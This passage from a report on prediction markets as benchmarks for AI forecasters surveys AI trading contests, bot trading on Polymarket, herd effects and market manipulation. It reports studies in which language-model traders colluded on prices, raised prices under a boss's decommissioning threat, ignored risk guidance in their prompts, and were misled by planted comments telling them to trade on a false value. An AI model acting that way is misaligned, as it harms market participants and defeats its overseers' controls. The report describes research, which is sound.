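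Several models beat the market price well before an event resolved but fell behind it as resolution approached, probably because traders respond to news faster. A model that bets at a fixed time shortly before the outcome would therefore be trading when the market is hardest to beat.

### Foresight Arena: forecasts without trades

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed Foresight Arena to test AI agents' forecasts without having the agents trade. Each round has about seven Polymarket contracts, chosen for high volume and recent price movement. Before a deadline, an agent combines its forecasts with a secret random number, converts them into a short code called a hash, and posts the hash on a public blockchain. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the hash, so rivals can't copy them. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number. A program on the blockchain recomputes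 the hash and rejects the forecasts if it doesn't match the one posted, so the agent can't change its forecasts after the deadline.

At the deadline, the same program stores each contract's mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling offers. Once the contracts resolve, it calculates the agent's Alpha Score by subtracting the agent's Brier score from the mid-price's.

Removing trades means the test needs many questions. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 contracts, or 50 rounds at seven contracts a round. Detecting 0.01 takes about 200 rounds, and 0.005 takes nearly 800. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 20 rounds before drawing any conclusions about which agent is better.

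Foresight Arena can't yet show how well any AI forecasts. The paper's introduction describes a live system, but its leaderboard comes from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders. The simulation does illustrate what the score can detect. An agent that guessed at random scored −0.139, which is easy to distinguish from zero after 50 rounds. One that copied the market price with some random error scored −0.0077, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

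A public blockchain doesn't prevent every kind of selective reporting. Anyone can enter for free, so a developer could register 50 agents and advertise only the most successful. Each agent's record would be genuine, but a buyer who saw only the best one would overestimate its skill.

### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

Even when two traders have identical forecasts, one may profit while the other loses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, tested this with archived forecasts from an AI agent that had traded on Polymarket. They took 58 contracts that the AI considered underpriced and calculated what five trading rules would have earned:

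| Rule | Total stake | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 on every contract | $580 | −10.7% |
| More money where the AI saw a larger advantage | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 where that advantage exceeded five points | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on contracts that passed risk checks | $420 | −4.7% |
| Same checks, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | $820 | +15.9% |

The risk checks removed contracts if the data was old, little money was on offer, the AI's confidence was low or the bet overlapped too much with others. They ran as ordinary code outside the language model, so the model couldn't override them. Wang and colleagues say this is important because the models in Prediction Arena often failed to follow risk guidance in their prompts but couldn't exceed limits built into the software.

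The 55.5% loss shows the danger of trusting an AI most when it disagrees most with the market. A large gap between forecast and price can mean that the AI has found a bargain or that it has misunderstood something. Here, some of the largest gaps were very costly mistakes.

The 15.9% profit is much weaker evidence. It amounts to $131 on 42 trades, and the researchers valued unresolved contracts at their current price. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Even the forecasts that passed the checks scored 0.258. A forecaster this inaccurate can still make money if it correctly identifies mispriced contracts, but 42 trades are too few to distinguish that from luck. The live version of the system had gained $53.92 after 20 predictions, with $251 still in open positions.

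Training an AI to forecast more accurately doesn't necessarily make it profitable. In *The Losing Winner* (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, training made a trading agent more accurate but less profitable, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. This can happen because accuracy counts every correct call equally, while one large loss can cancel many small gains.

A real improvement in forecasting may be too small to trade on. *Forecasting Future Language* tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts about words in earnings calls. The best blend of the model's forecast and the market price gave the price 70% of the weight and had a Brier score of 0.1392, against 0.1402 for the market alone. If the blend's probabilities were exactly correct, that 0.001 advantage would mean prices were typically off by about 3 cents. Trading would cost up to 1.75 cents under Kalshi's old fee, plus 1 to 2.5 cents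 for half of a typical spread. The study did not simulate any trades.

### Contests in crypto and stocks

Stock and cryptocurrency contests get more publicity than prediction-market tests but provide less evidence about judgment. Traders in these contests bet on price movements, which don't resolve to Yes or No, and they usually don't state a probability that can be scored. A single market-wide rise or fall can also decide the result.

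In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the AI lab Nof1, six models each had $10,000 to trade crypto perpetuals for just over two weeks in October and November 2025. These contracts follow a coin's price and never expire, and traders can use leverage to make bets larger than their stake. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
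| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the six models lost about 30% of their money. They had the same prompts but traded in different directions. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini shorted coins, or bet that their prices would fall, more often than the others, while Claude rarely did. Coins often rise and fall together, so a model with several positions in the same direction was in effect making one large bet. The models also stated their confidence in each trade, but Ren and colleagues report that this didn't track performance.

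Nof1's founder blamed the inputs for part of the result. He said in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models "don't really handle numerical time-series data very well", but the contest gave them only that kind of data. The winner's 22% gain is weak evidence of skill. If six models with no skill each had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 98% of the time.

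In the next season, the models traded US stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, describes eight models that traded with $10,000 each from November 20 to December 3, 2025. Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 won with a gain of 12.11% and that most of the others lost money. An early version of Grok 4.20 lost 20% in Prediction Arena, which began less than six weeks later.

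Other contests have produced similarly unstable results. Ren and colleagues report that in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 had the best return on stocks but lost more than 30% on prediction markets because it overreacted. In DeepFund, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, but the S&P 500 fell 6.9% in that time, so a model could have lost money simply by owning shares. In NextFund, the ranking of models changed from quarter to quarter.

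The choice of benchmark can also change the conclusion. The first version of the StockBench study reported that most models did worse than buying a set of shares and holding them. The revised version reported that most did better, but the comparison portfolio gained only 0.4%.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports the largest test, with enough agents that a few lucky winners would not distort the results. It covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All used the same Qwen model and chose among 12 memecoins, which are coins based on internet jokes. The study found no sign that the agents could predict which way prices would move. A second group, which traded mostly simulated money from June to August 2026, lost money and did worse than a benchmark based on ordinary traders. The agents followed strategies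 that their users had written, so the users may be partly responsible for the poor results.

### Has any AI made a lasting profit?

None of these tests has shown an AI making a lasting profit after costs. The gains came over a few weeks or less, from a few dozen trades, or from simulated orders. The losses don't prove that current AI can't profit, because most of the models tested are several versions behind today's best and many had only basic tools. The AIs that nearly matched professional forecasters in the summer of 2026 were specialized systems that their developers had spent months improving.

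Published results may also misrepresent private ones. Someone with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret, because rivals who learn how it works can make the same trades until they are no longer profitable. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted the next day's stock returns from headlines, but less well as more people used such models. On prediction markets, traders can often bet only small amounts at a good price, and a trader who can already fund every worthwhile bet gains nothing by advertising for investors.

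Other developers have a reason to publicize profits, particularly if they sell trading bots or subscriptions. They can run many accounts and show customers the best one. Failed systems usually go unreported. It is therefore hard to estimate from public examples how often AI traders succeed.

Polymarket's public trading records show how much each account made, but not whether a person, a simple program or a language model controls it. Some of the 3% of accounts that profit persistently could be run by AIs without outsiders knowing. A developer could provide much better evidence by naming an account in advance, disclosing any others it runs, and letting its AI trade through the named account for a year across unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues made their agent's account public, but its first 20 predictions are far too few to show a lasting profit.

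## What happens to the check when AIs set the price

A market price is an outside check on an AI only if something other than the AI produced it. That was safe to assume when people did nearly all the trading. Programs now make most of the trades on Polymarket, although many of them probably trade without forecasting the outcome.

### How much trading is automated

Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) covers all 2.3 million wallets (blockchain accounts) that traded on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. It counts a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, the wallet placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. About one wallet in 200 met this test. Those wallets accounted for 63% of the trades but only 28% of the money traded.

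According to Bloomberg's analysis, summarized in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, about 5% of wallets account for 75% of Polymarket's volume. Bitquery selected wallets by their timing, while Bloomberg's group consists of high-volume traders that Chepkova (2026), in *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, describes as only likely to be automated. The busiest traders on any market produce most of its volume, whether or not they are bots.

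Bitquery's strict test misses bots that trade slowly or take breaks, so its figures are minimums. Both studies also leave out Kalshi, the larger market, which doesn't release this kind of user data, according to Pew Research Center. Kalshi had 80.5% of prediction-market volume in one week of September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Automation matters less in markets that are further from settling, which test judgment best. In Bitquery's data, machine-run wallets traded 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling, but only 16% in markets more than a week from settling. But their overall share roughly doubled between September 2025 and July 2026.

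Few of these bots need a language model. A program can follow the price of bitcoin and trade five-minute contracts on it using a few lines of arithmetic. The busiest wallet by fees made nearly six million trades in 11 months, typically a second or two apart. A language model that searches the news before each forecast couldn't work at that speed, although it could have written the program. A language model that trades only four times a day would count as a person under Bitquery's test. Nobody has published a good count of language-model traders on prediction markets.

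Ordinary investors can now use such agents too. In September 2026 the investing app Public began offering AI agents that trade on Kalshi. A user describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the user approves them (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The rules then run as ordinary code, so the AI may help design a strategy without forecasting anything when the trades are made. Robinhood had a broader launch the same month, and its customers can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The crypto exchange Coinbase had let customers connect AI agents to their accounts in June (PYMNTS, 2026, *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts*).

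### How AI trading weakens the benchmark

Let p be the AI's forecast and h the probability that the other traders would have settled on without it. Suppose the contract price c is a weighted average of the two:

c = λp + (1 − λ)h

The weight λ runs from 0, when the AI has no influence on the price, to 1, when it sets the price alone. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so λ would be the AI's share of that wealth.

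With q as the true probability, the AI's expected market-relative skill is (c − q)² − (p − q)², as before. If the AI is exactly right, then p = q and the second term is zero. The price's error is

c − q = λq + (1 − λ)h − q = (1 − λ)(h − q)

so the AI's expected skill is

(1 − λ)²(h − q)²

Without the AI's trades, the price would have been h and the AI's expected skill would have been (h − q)². At λ = 0.8, its measured advantage is 0.2², or 4%, of that amount.

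If the other traders are right instead, then h = q and the price's error is λ(p − q). The AI's expected skill is

λ²(p − q)² − (p − q)² = −(1 − λ²)(p − q)²

At λ = 0.8, the AI keeps 1 − 0.64, or 36%, of its measured penalty.

For example, suppose the AI says 80%, the other traders say 50%, and λ is 0.8. The price is 74 cents whoever is right:

| True chance | Who is right | AI's expected skill against the other traders | Against the price |
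| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | The AI | +0.0900 | +0.0036 |
| 50% | The other traders | −0.0900 | −0.0324 |

When the AI is right, its average advantage over the other traders would reach twice its standard error after about 28 independent questions. Its average advantage over the price would take about 710 independent questions to reach the same threshold.

The price can also make an AI look worse than the people it trades with when it is just as good. Suppose half the questions are like the first row and half are like the second. The AI and the other traders are then equally accurate, but the AI's average skill against the price is −0.0144 because the price blends their forecasts and is more accurate than either.

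In this example, agreement between the AI and the market is almost no evidence that the AI is right, because most of the price is the AI's own forecast. The gap between the 80% forecast and the 74-cent price would still be six points if the AI were badly wrong.

When AIs set the price, the tester loses a good measure of how hard the questions were. The AI's Brier score against outcomes doesn't depend on the price.

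This can happen even if the AI being tested doesn't trade, because other AIs with similar forecasts could move the price in the same way.

Bitquery's 63% is a share of trades, not an estimate of λ. Many bots offer to buy and sell at slightly different prices and earn the spread, which adds trades without adding a forecast. The weight of language models' forecasts is unknown and probably still small in busy markets. It could be large in a thinly traded one, where a single well-funded agent could supply much of the money.

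The formula also treats λ and h as fixed. If an AI pushes a price too high, other traders may bet more money against it, which reduces λ. Or they may assume that the buyer knows something and raise their own estimates, which moves h toward the AI's forecast. The second response would weaken the benchmark further.

Giving the richest traders the most weight makes prices more accurate if those traders became rich by forecasting well. Some bots may have become rich by trading well instead. The Edge Singapore reports research by Joshua Della Vedova, a professor at the University of San Diego, in which most bots lost money, but the winners earned enough by buying earlier and at better prices to put bots ahead as a group. Ordinary traders picked the winning side more often, although win rates are a poor measure of forecasting skill.

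### The case for better prices

Automated trading can also make prices more accurate, which would make the market a harder test for every AI. Stock markets provide some evidence for this. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews studies in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. High-frequency traders also tended to trade against temporary pricing errors. But in the "flash crash" of May 2010, they amplified a price fall they hadn't started.

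AI traders seem well suited to removing some errors in prediction markets. An AI can read thousands of contracts and notice when one implies another, so related prices should contradict each other less often. It can also trade on a news report within seconds, even at night or in markets too small to interest a professional.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models grew. When the models were the only traders, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that language models improve prices, because the models could see the true value and only had to buy below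 it and sell above it.

A harder test is whether AI traders can combine information that is split among them. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each of three AI traders private information about a Yes/No question. Their combined information determined the answer, but each trader had to infer what the others knew from how they moved the price. In 1,772 markets with eight models, the median price of the winning contract was nearly $1 on the two easier kinds of problem, 73 cents on a harder kind, and 50 cents, no better than a coin toss, on the hardest.

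Newer models tested in April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on all but the hardest problems. On those, prices that had settled near the wrong answer tended to settle near 50 cents instead. That still helps anyone who uses the price as a benchmark, because 50 cents is less misleading than a wrong price of 5 cents. Galanis notes that people reach a similar limit in experiments that also require reasoning about what others know.

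### Who pays for new information?

Grossman and Stiglitz argued that some mispricing has to remain to pay for research. Fast AI traders could reduce that payment without doing the research themselves. Suppose a trader spends $10,000 on a private poll and learns that a candidate's chance is 60%, when the contract costs 50 cents. Buying 100,000 contracts would earn an expected 10 cents on each, just enough to pay for the poll. But if AI traders notice unusual buying after the first 10,000 contracts and push the price to 58 cents, the remaining 90,000 earn only 2 cents each, and the total expected gain falls to $2,800. The price still moves most of the way to 60 cents, but the trader won't pay for a poll before the next election.

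Galanis cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering in this way and so make prices less informative about an asset's value.

But AI also makes some research much cheaper, so traders can profit from correcting smaller pricing errors. Galanis also cites a 2025 study by Dugast and Foucault in which abundant data made prices more informative. The overall effect may depend on the kind of information. Prices could get better at reflecting public documents, which AIs can read cheaply, and worse at reflecting facts that cost money to discover, such as the result of a private poll. An AI that matched such a price would show that it reads public documents as well as its rivals do, which is a narrower skill than forecasting.

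### When AI traders make the same mistakes

Adding traders improves a price only if their mistakes differ. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested this by having copies of the same model trade in a simulated prediction market. Their measure of how many independent forecasters a group is worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of traders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand would also be worth about 1.4. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

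Using models from different companies lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten traders worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. But at that correlation, adding more traders could never make the group worth more than 2.5 independent forecasters.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two answers. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78% and the correlation of errors from 0.47 to 0.75. Training that improves each AI trader could therefore leave a market with less varied opinions.

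These correlations may not carry over to real forecasts. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and models trained on the same web pages are especially likely to make the same mistakes on such questions. Each question had a known answer, and most of the models were small. Real AI traders also use different news sources and instructions, which should make their errors less alike.

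Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain. What remained was more similar among more capable models. The analysis compares 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide.

They also showed that shared information can reverse the benefit of AI trading. In another version of their simulated market, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. As more language models joined, the price became less accurate, and when they were the only traders, its average error was five to seven times the baseline. With neutral comments, the models still made the price more accurate.

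The experiment is extreme because no trader had a different source of news and the comments included instructions. But a milder version could happen on a real market if thousands of retail agents running on a few companies' models read the same mistaken or planted article. An AI tested at that moment would probably make the same mistake, and the price would appear to confirm its forecast.

### Do AI traders collude?

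Traders who know an asset's value can make more money by hiding part of what they know. If two of them buy heavily, they push the price up and reduce each other's profit. If both buy less, which they can do without an explicit agreement, they share a larger gain and the price stays further from the asset's value.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning programs can end up trading this way. The programs use a method called Q-learning and are not language models. Each keeps a table of how profitable various trades have been in various situations, usually picks the best one, and occasionally tries another at random. Several of these programs are given the asset's true value and trade alongside others who trade at random or don't react to news. A market maker who can't tell which traders are informed sets the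 price.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways in which the programs learn to trade cautiously. In markets with little random trading, a large price movement shows that somebody has traded aggressively. The programs respond by trading aggressively too, which reduces everyone's profit, so each program earns more by staying cautious. In noisier markets, the programs become cautious through a learning error. A program that trades heavily sometimes loses a lot by bad luck, and then doesn't trade heavily often enough to learn that the loss was a fluke. In both cases, the programs earned more than competitive traders would have, and prices became less informative.

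Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, disputes that this is collusion, arguing that collusion means having a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, offer a more precise test. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats, so they copied a running market, forced one trader to cheat in the copy, and watched how its rival responded. In their main trading test, Q-learning programs went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behavior. But the rival never reacted, and the cheater made more money. The programs traded cautiously because of the learning error, without any threat of punishment.

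The size of the error matters more than its cause to anyone using the price as a benchmark. The formulas for Tran and Yu's market with two informed traders imply that the price moves, on average, two thirds of the way to the true value if the traders compete, but only half of the way if they behave like a cartel.

Language models have mostly shown weaker signs of collusion. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, created a market with five sellers, whose goods cost them $80 each, and five buyers, who valued the goods at $100. The competitive price was therefore $90. All the traders in the main experiments used GPT-4.1, and each session had 30 rounds:

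| Condition | Average price | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $86.18–$89.69 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $88.06–$92.87 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–$87.30 |
| Messages, with pressure from a boss | $96.26 | $95.84–$96.60 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $95.65–$96.55 |

The sellers' reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate when they could send messages, but their average price stayed at about the competitive level. They also made less total profit, because asking for high prices lost them sales. Prices rose clearly only when the boss sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy profit margins. That is close to an order to charge more, and a seller could obey it without colluding. Once the boss had made this threat, the overseer had almost no effect on prices.

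High prices alone wouldn't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which human traders reliably reach the competitive price. Its language-model traders never fully did, though GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Tran and Yu tested nine language models in a price-setting game and found that only one punished cheaters. Most of the others reached cartel-like prices by following crude rules that ignored market conditions.

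Where language models do keep prices high together, small differences between them can break the pattern. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had models based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly as competing sellers. Here is how far their prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two that plan for the long term | 22% |
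| One long-term, one short-term | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three long-term | 36% |
| Four long-term | 11% |
| Five long-term | 3% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both long-term | 21% |

Adding a third seller raised prices further, so more competition doesn't help immediately. Using models of different sizes didn't help either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

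All of this evidence on collusion comes from simulations with a handful of traders, where no one else can join. On Polymarket, anyone who thinks a contract is too cheap can buy it, and thousands of accounts with different aims and methods are looking for such contracts. Lasting collusion therefore seems unlikely in a busy market, but more plausible in a thin one where two or three bots make nearly all the offers. Those bots may also trade against each other in thousands of other markets, which would give them time to learn how the others respond, and public prices would make it easier to detect when one breaks from the pattern by offering a better price.

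### Partial remedies

One remedy is to use prices from before AI trading became common. These contain little AI judgment, but the contracts have already resolved, so testing a current AI on them is a backtest and risks leaking the outcomes to the AI. Old prices can also show how hard a type of question used to be, such as a Senate race a month before the vote. Using them as a benchmark for forecasts of new races assumes that the new races are about as predictable as the old ones.

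On a live market, a tester can record the price just before its own AI trades. This removes the AI's direct effect on the benchmark but not the effect of similar AIs that have already traded.

A panel of human forecasters can provide a benchmark that AI traders don't set. The Pros in FutureEval partly serve this purpose, since they can't see the bots' forecasts. A strict panel would also have to avoid market prices and AI tools, including AI summaries of the news. That would make it more independent but probably less accurate, because the best human forecasters now have good reasons to use both. Panels are also expensive and usually answer too few questions to measure small differences.

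Platforms could also require operators to label their automated accounts, which are currently hard to recognize from public profiles. In Bitquery's study, 77% of the machine-run wallets had an ordinary, user-chosen username. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider disclosing which model is trading. This would be more useful than a general "bot" label, because a market maker's simple program affects the benchmark very differently from a language model trading on its own election forecast.

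If a tester knew the AI traders' forecast and its weight in the price, it could work out what the other traders believed by rearranging the earlier formula:

h = (c − λp) / (1 − λ)

With a price of 74 cents, an AI forecast of 80% and λ = 0.8, this gives (0.74 − 0.64) / 0.2 = 50%, the correct answer. But small errors in the inputs can change the result a lot. If the true price were 75 cents, perhaps because the last trade was out of date, the answer would be 55%. If the tester thought λ was 0.7, the answer would be 60%. At λ = 0.2, the same one-cent error in the price would change the answer by only 1.25 points, so the correction works best when AI traders have little influence on the price, which is also when the tester needs it least.

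## Manipulated prices, manipulated settlements and forecasts that change the event

AI traders can weaken a benchmark without anyone intending it, but manipulators do so deliberately by moving the contract price, interfering with how the contract settles, or changing the event.

### Paying for a false price

People can have reasons other than trading profit to push a price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) notes that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. The developer of an AI forecaster could have a similar motive. Suppose the AI and the market both give an event a 60% chance, and both are right. If the developer buys enough No contracts to push the price of Yes down to 50 cents just as the tester records it, the AI's expected market-relative skill rises from 0 to 0.01, even though the AI hasn't improved. That increase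 is more than half of the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench.

The classic reply is that manipulators lose money to the traders who correct the price. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and a manipulator buys Yes until it costs 60 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can now buy No for 40 cents and expect to receive 50 cents on average. Informed traders profit from the manipulator just as they profit from fans who overpay to bet on their own team. If traders expect frequent manipulation, research becomes more profitable and more people do it, so the price could end up more accurate than it would have been without manipulators.

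Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea set out this argument in a 2009 model. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarizes it along with a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter. In that study, other traders anticipated and discounted the manipulators' biased orders, so prices stayed as accurate as before. But laboratory markets are usually small and artificial. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the traders are typically undergraduates betting on something like the number of balls in an urn.

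Other traders can correct a manipulated price only if they know it is wrong and have enough money to move it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets with strict limits on how much one person can hold. Without those limits, a trader with enough money may be able to keep a price wrong for some time.

### Random trades in 817 markets

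It is hard to tell from past cases whether manipulation worked, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this by manipulating prices at random. In each of 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024, they bought enough Yes to raise the price by five percentage points, bought enough No to lower it by five, or did nothing. The trades were not based on any information, so in an efficient market their effects should have disappeared.

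The trades opened a gap of about ten points between the average prices in the Yes and No groups. Other traders closed less than half of it in two months:

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day gap has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

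Some markets resisted manipulation better than others. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, traders closed 47% of the gap in a week, compared with 23% in other markets. They closed 33% in markets with more than the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. These comparisons are less certain than the main result. Only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus, and those markets may differ in other ways. The clearest difference was associated with recent trading. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours and 8.1 points in the others.

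Rasooly and Rozzi model two possible reasons the effects lasted. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they bet only a little against a price that is slightly wrong. In a simulation, 11 traders whose beliefs never changed reversed only about 40% of a push from 50 to 55 cents. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence. Someone who thought the chance was 50% and sees a price of 55 cents may wonder what the buyer knew. If traders fully adopt the market price as their belief, nobody pushes it back.

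These markets were tiny. They had an average of 27 traders when the researchers traded, and the researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than $2 worth of play money to move. In a follow-up, they made four-point pushes in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders again reversed part of each push, perhaps faster, but the effect was still visible six days later. In an earlier experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, large bets on racehorses stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes, but he canceled those bets before the races.

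Nobody has run such an experiment on Polymarket's or Kalshi's largest contracts. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a manipulated price change of the same size might last longer there, because it would cost other traders more to reverse and would look more like informed trading.

Random errors of this size hardly matter for AI testing, since a five-point gap changes the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger, because the manipulator can choose the question, direction and timing. A tester can make manipulation more expensive by averaging the price over several hours, choosing a secret, random recording time, and excluding contracts whose prices a few dollars can move.

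### How AI traders could help or hurt

On Manifold, the experiment's effects lasted for two months even though bots that look for mispriced markets already did much of the trading. Better AI traders might do more to correct prices. An AI can make its own estimate on a neglected question for very little money, which would give other traders an independent figure to compare with the price, as Metaculus apparently did.

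An AI that copies the market price, as GPT-4.5 mostly did on ForecastBench, would pass on a false price as its own forecast. If many traders consulted such an AI, each might take its forecast as independent support for the false price. No experiment has yet measured either effect.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no one has manipulated the market. In a 2022 laboratory study by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, which Rasooly and Rozzi cite, participants acted as managers who could use market prices to make decisions. They made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and suspecting manipulation also led them to neglect the prices and make worse decisions. Similarly, if a market contradicts a company's AI adviser, managers who suspect manipulation could dismiss the price and miss a warning that the AI may be wrong.

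### Moving the number that settles the bet

A trader can also manipulate the number that determines who gets paid, rather than the contract's price. In Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin market, an Up contract pays $1 if bitcoin ends the window at or above its starting price. Suppose bitcoin starts at $80,000 and stands at $79,990 with ten seconds left. Someone who has bought Up contracts cheaply can buy bitcoin until its price passes $80,000, collect the payout and then sell the bitcoin.

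Dai and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16,073 windows between February 12, when trading in the contract began, and April 8, 2026. They combined Polymarket's public trading records, which covered about 243,000 accounts, with bitcoin trades on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The contract was settled using an average price across many exchanges, but Binance's price stayed close to that average.

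After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance jumped in the last ten seconds of the windows. Relative to the rest of the window, it was 50% higher than before the launch. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows when the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents, where a small push was most likely to change the result. In those windows, about a quarter of bitcoin's last-second price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

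The researchers then labeled as manipulated the tenth of windows (1,613) with the most lopsided final trading compared with the rest of the window. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end, that side lost 1% of normal windows. It lost 34% of the manipulated windows in which the final trading went against it. This comparison overstates the effect of manipulation because heavy selling lowers a price whatever the reason, and because the normal windows include those in which late trading favored the likely winner.

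The study's estimate of the profits is also uncertain. The study counts an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. The 821 accounts that qualified made $8.2 million in those windows and roughly broke even in the others. But selecting accounts by profit will always produce a profitable group, and accounts that were just lucky would also break even elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that some may have been lucky. The figure also does not subtract fees or any losses from trading bitcoin.

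Dai and colleagues argue against the innocent explanation that firms that had sold Up contracts were buying bitcoin to protect themselves. These firms' exposure built up throughout the window, while the bitcoin buying came almost entirely at the end. Late trading also sometimes overturned the result when one side was nearly certain to win, and a firm has little left to protect at that point.

### What happened when the rule changed

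Dai and colleagues propose, as remedies, lengthening the window or settling on an average price. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same settlement method, but its final jump in the trading imbalance was only about 7%, and prices did not reverse afterward. A longer window gives bitcoin more time to move well away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the result.

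Polymarket adopted the other remedy in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study. The contract now settles on a 60-second average, so a push that lasts ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. After the change, the extra last-second trading in closely contested windows and the price reversal both disappeared. Late trading against a strong favorite no longer made the favorite noticeably more likely to lose. These results are the best evidence that the earlier trades were manipulation, since hedgers would still have had positions to protect.

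A simple program can carry out the attack without a language model, by watching all 288 windows in a day and acting whenever the price is close enough. The trading records don't show whether anyone used AI. These contracts were popular, yet for months a small group of traders could apparently decide some of the results, so high volume doesn't guarantee a reliable outcome.

### When token holders decide

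Other resolutions depend on votes. When a Polymarket question is disputed twice, UMA token holders vote on the answer, with votes in proportion to the tokens they have committed. The system rewards people who vote with the majority and penalizes those who don't. This is meant to favor the truth, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. But it also gives small holders a reason to vote the way they expect large holders to vote.

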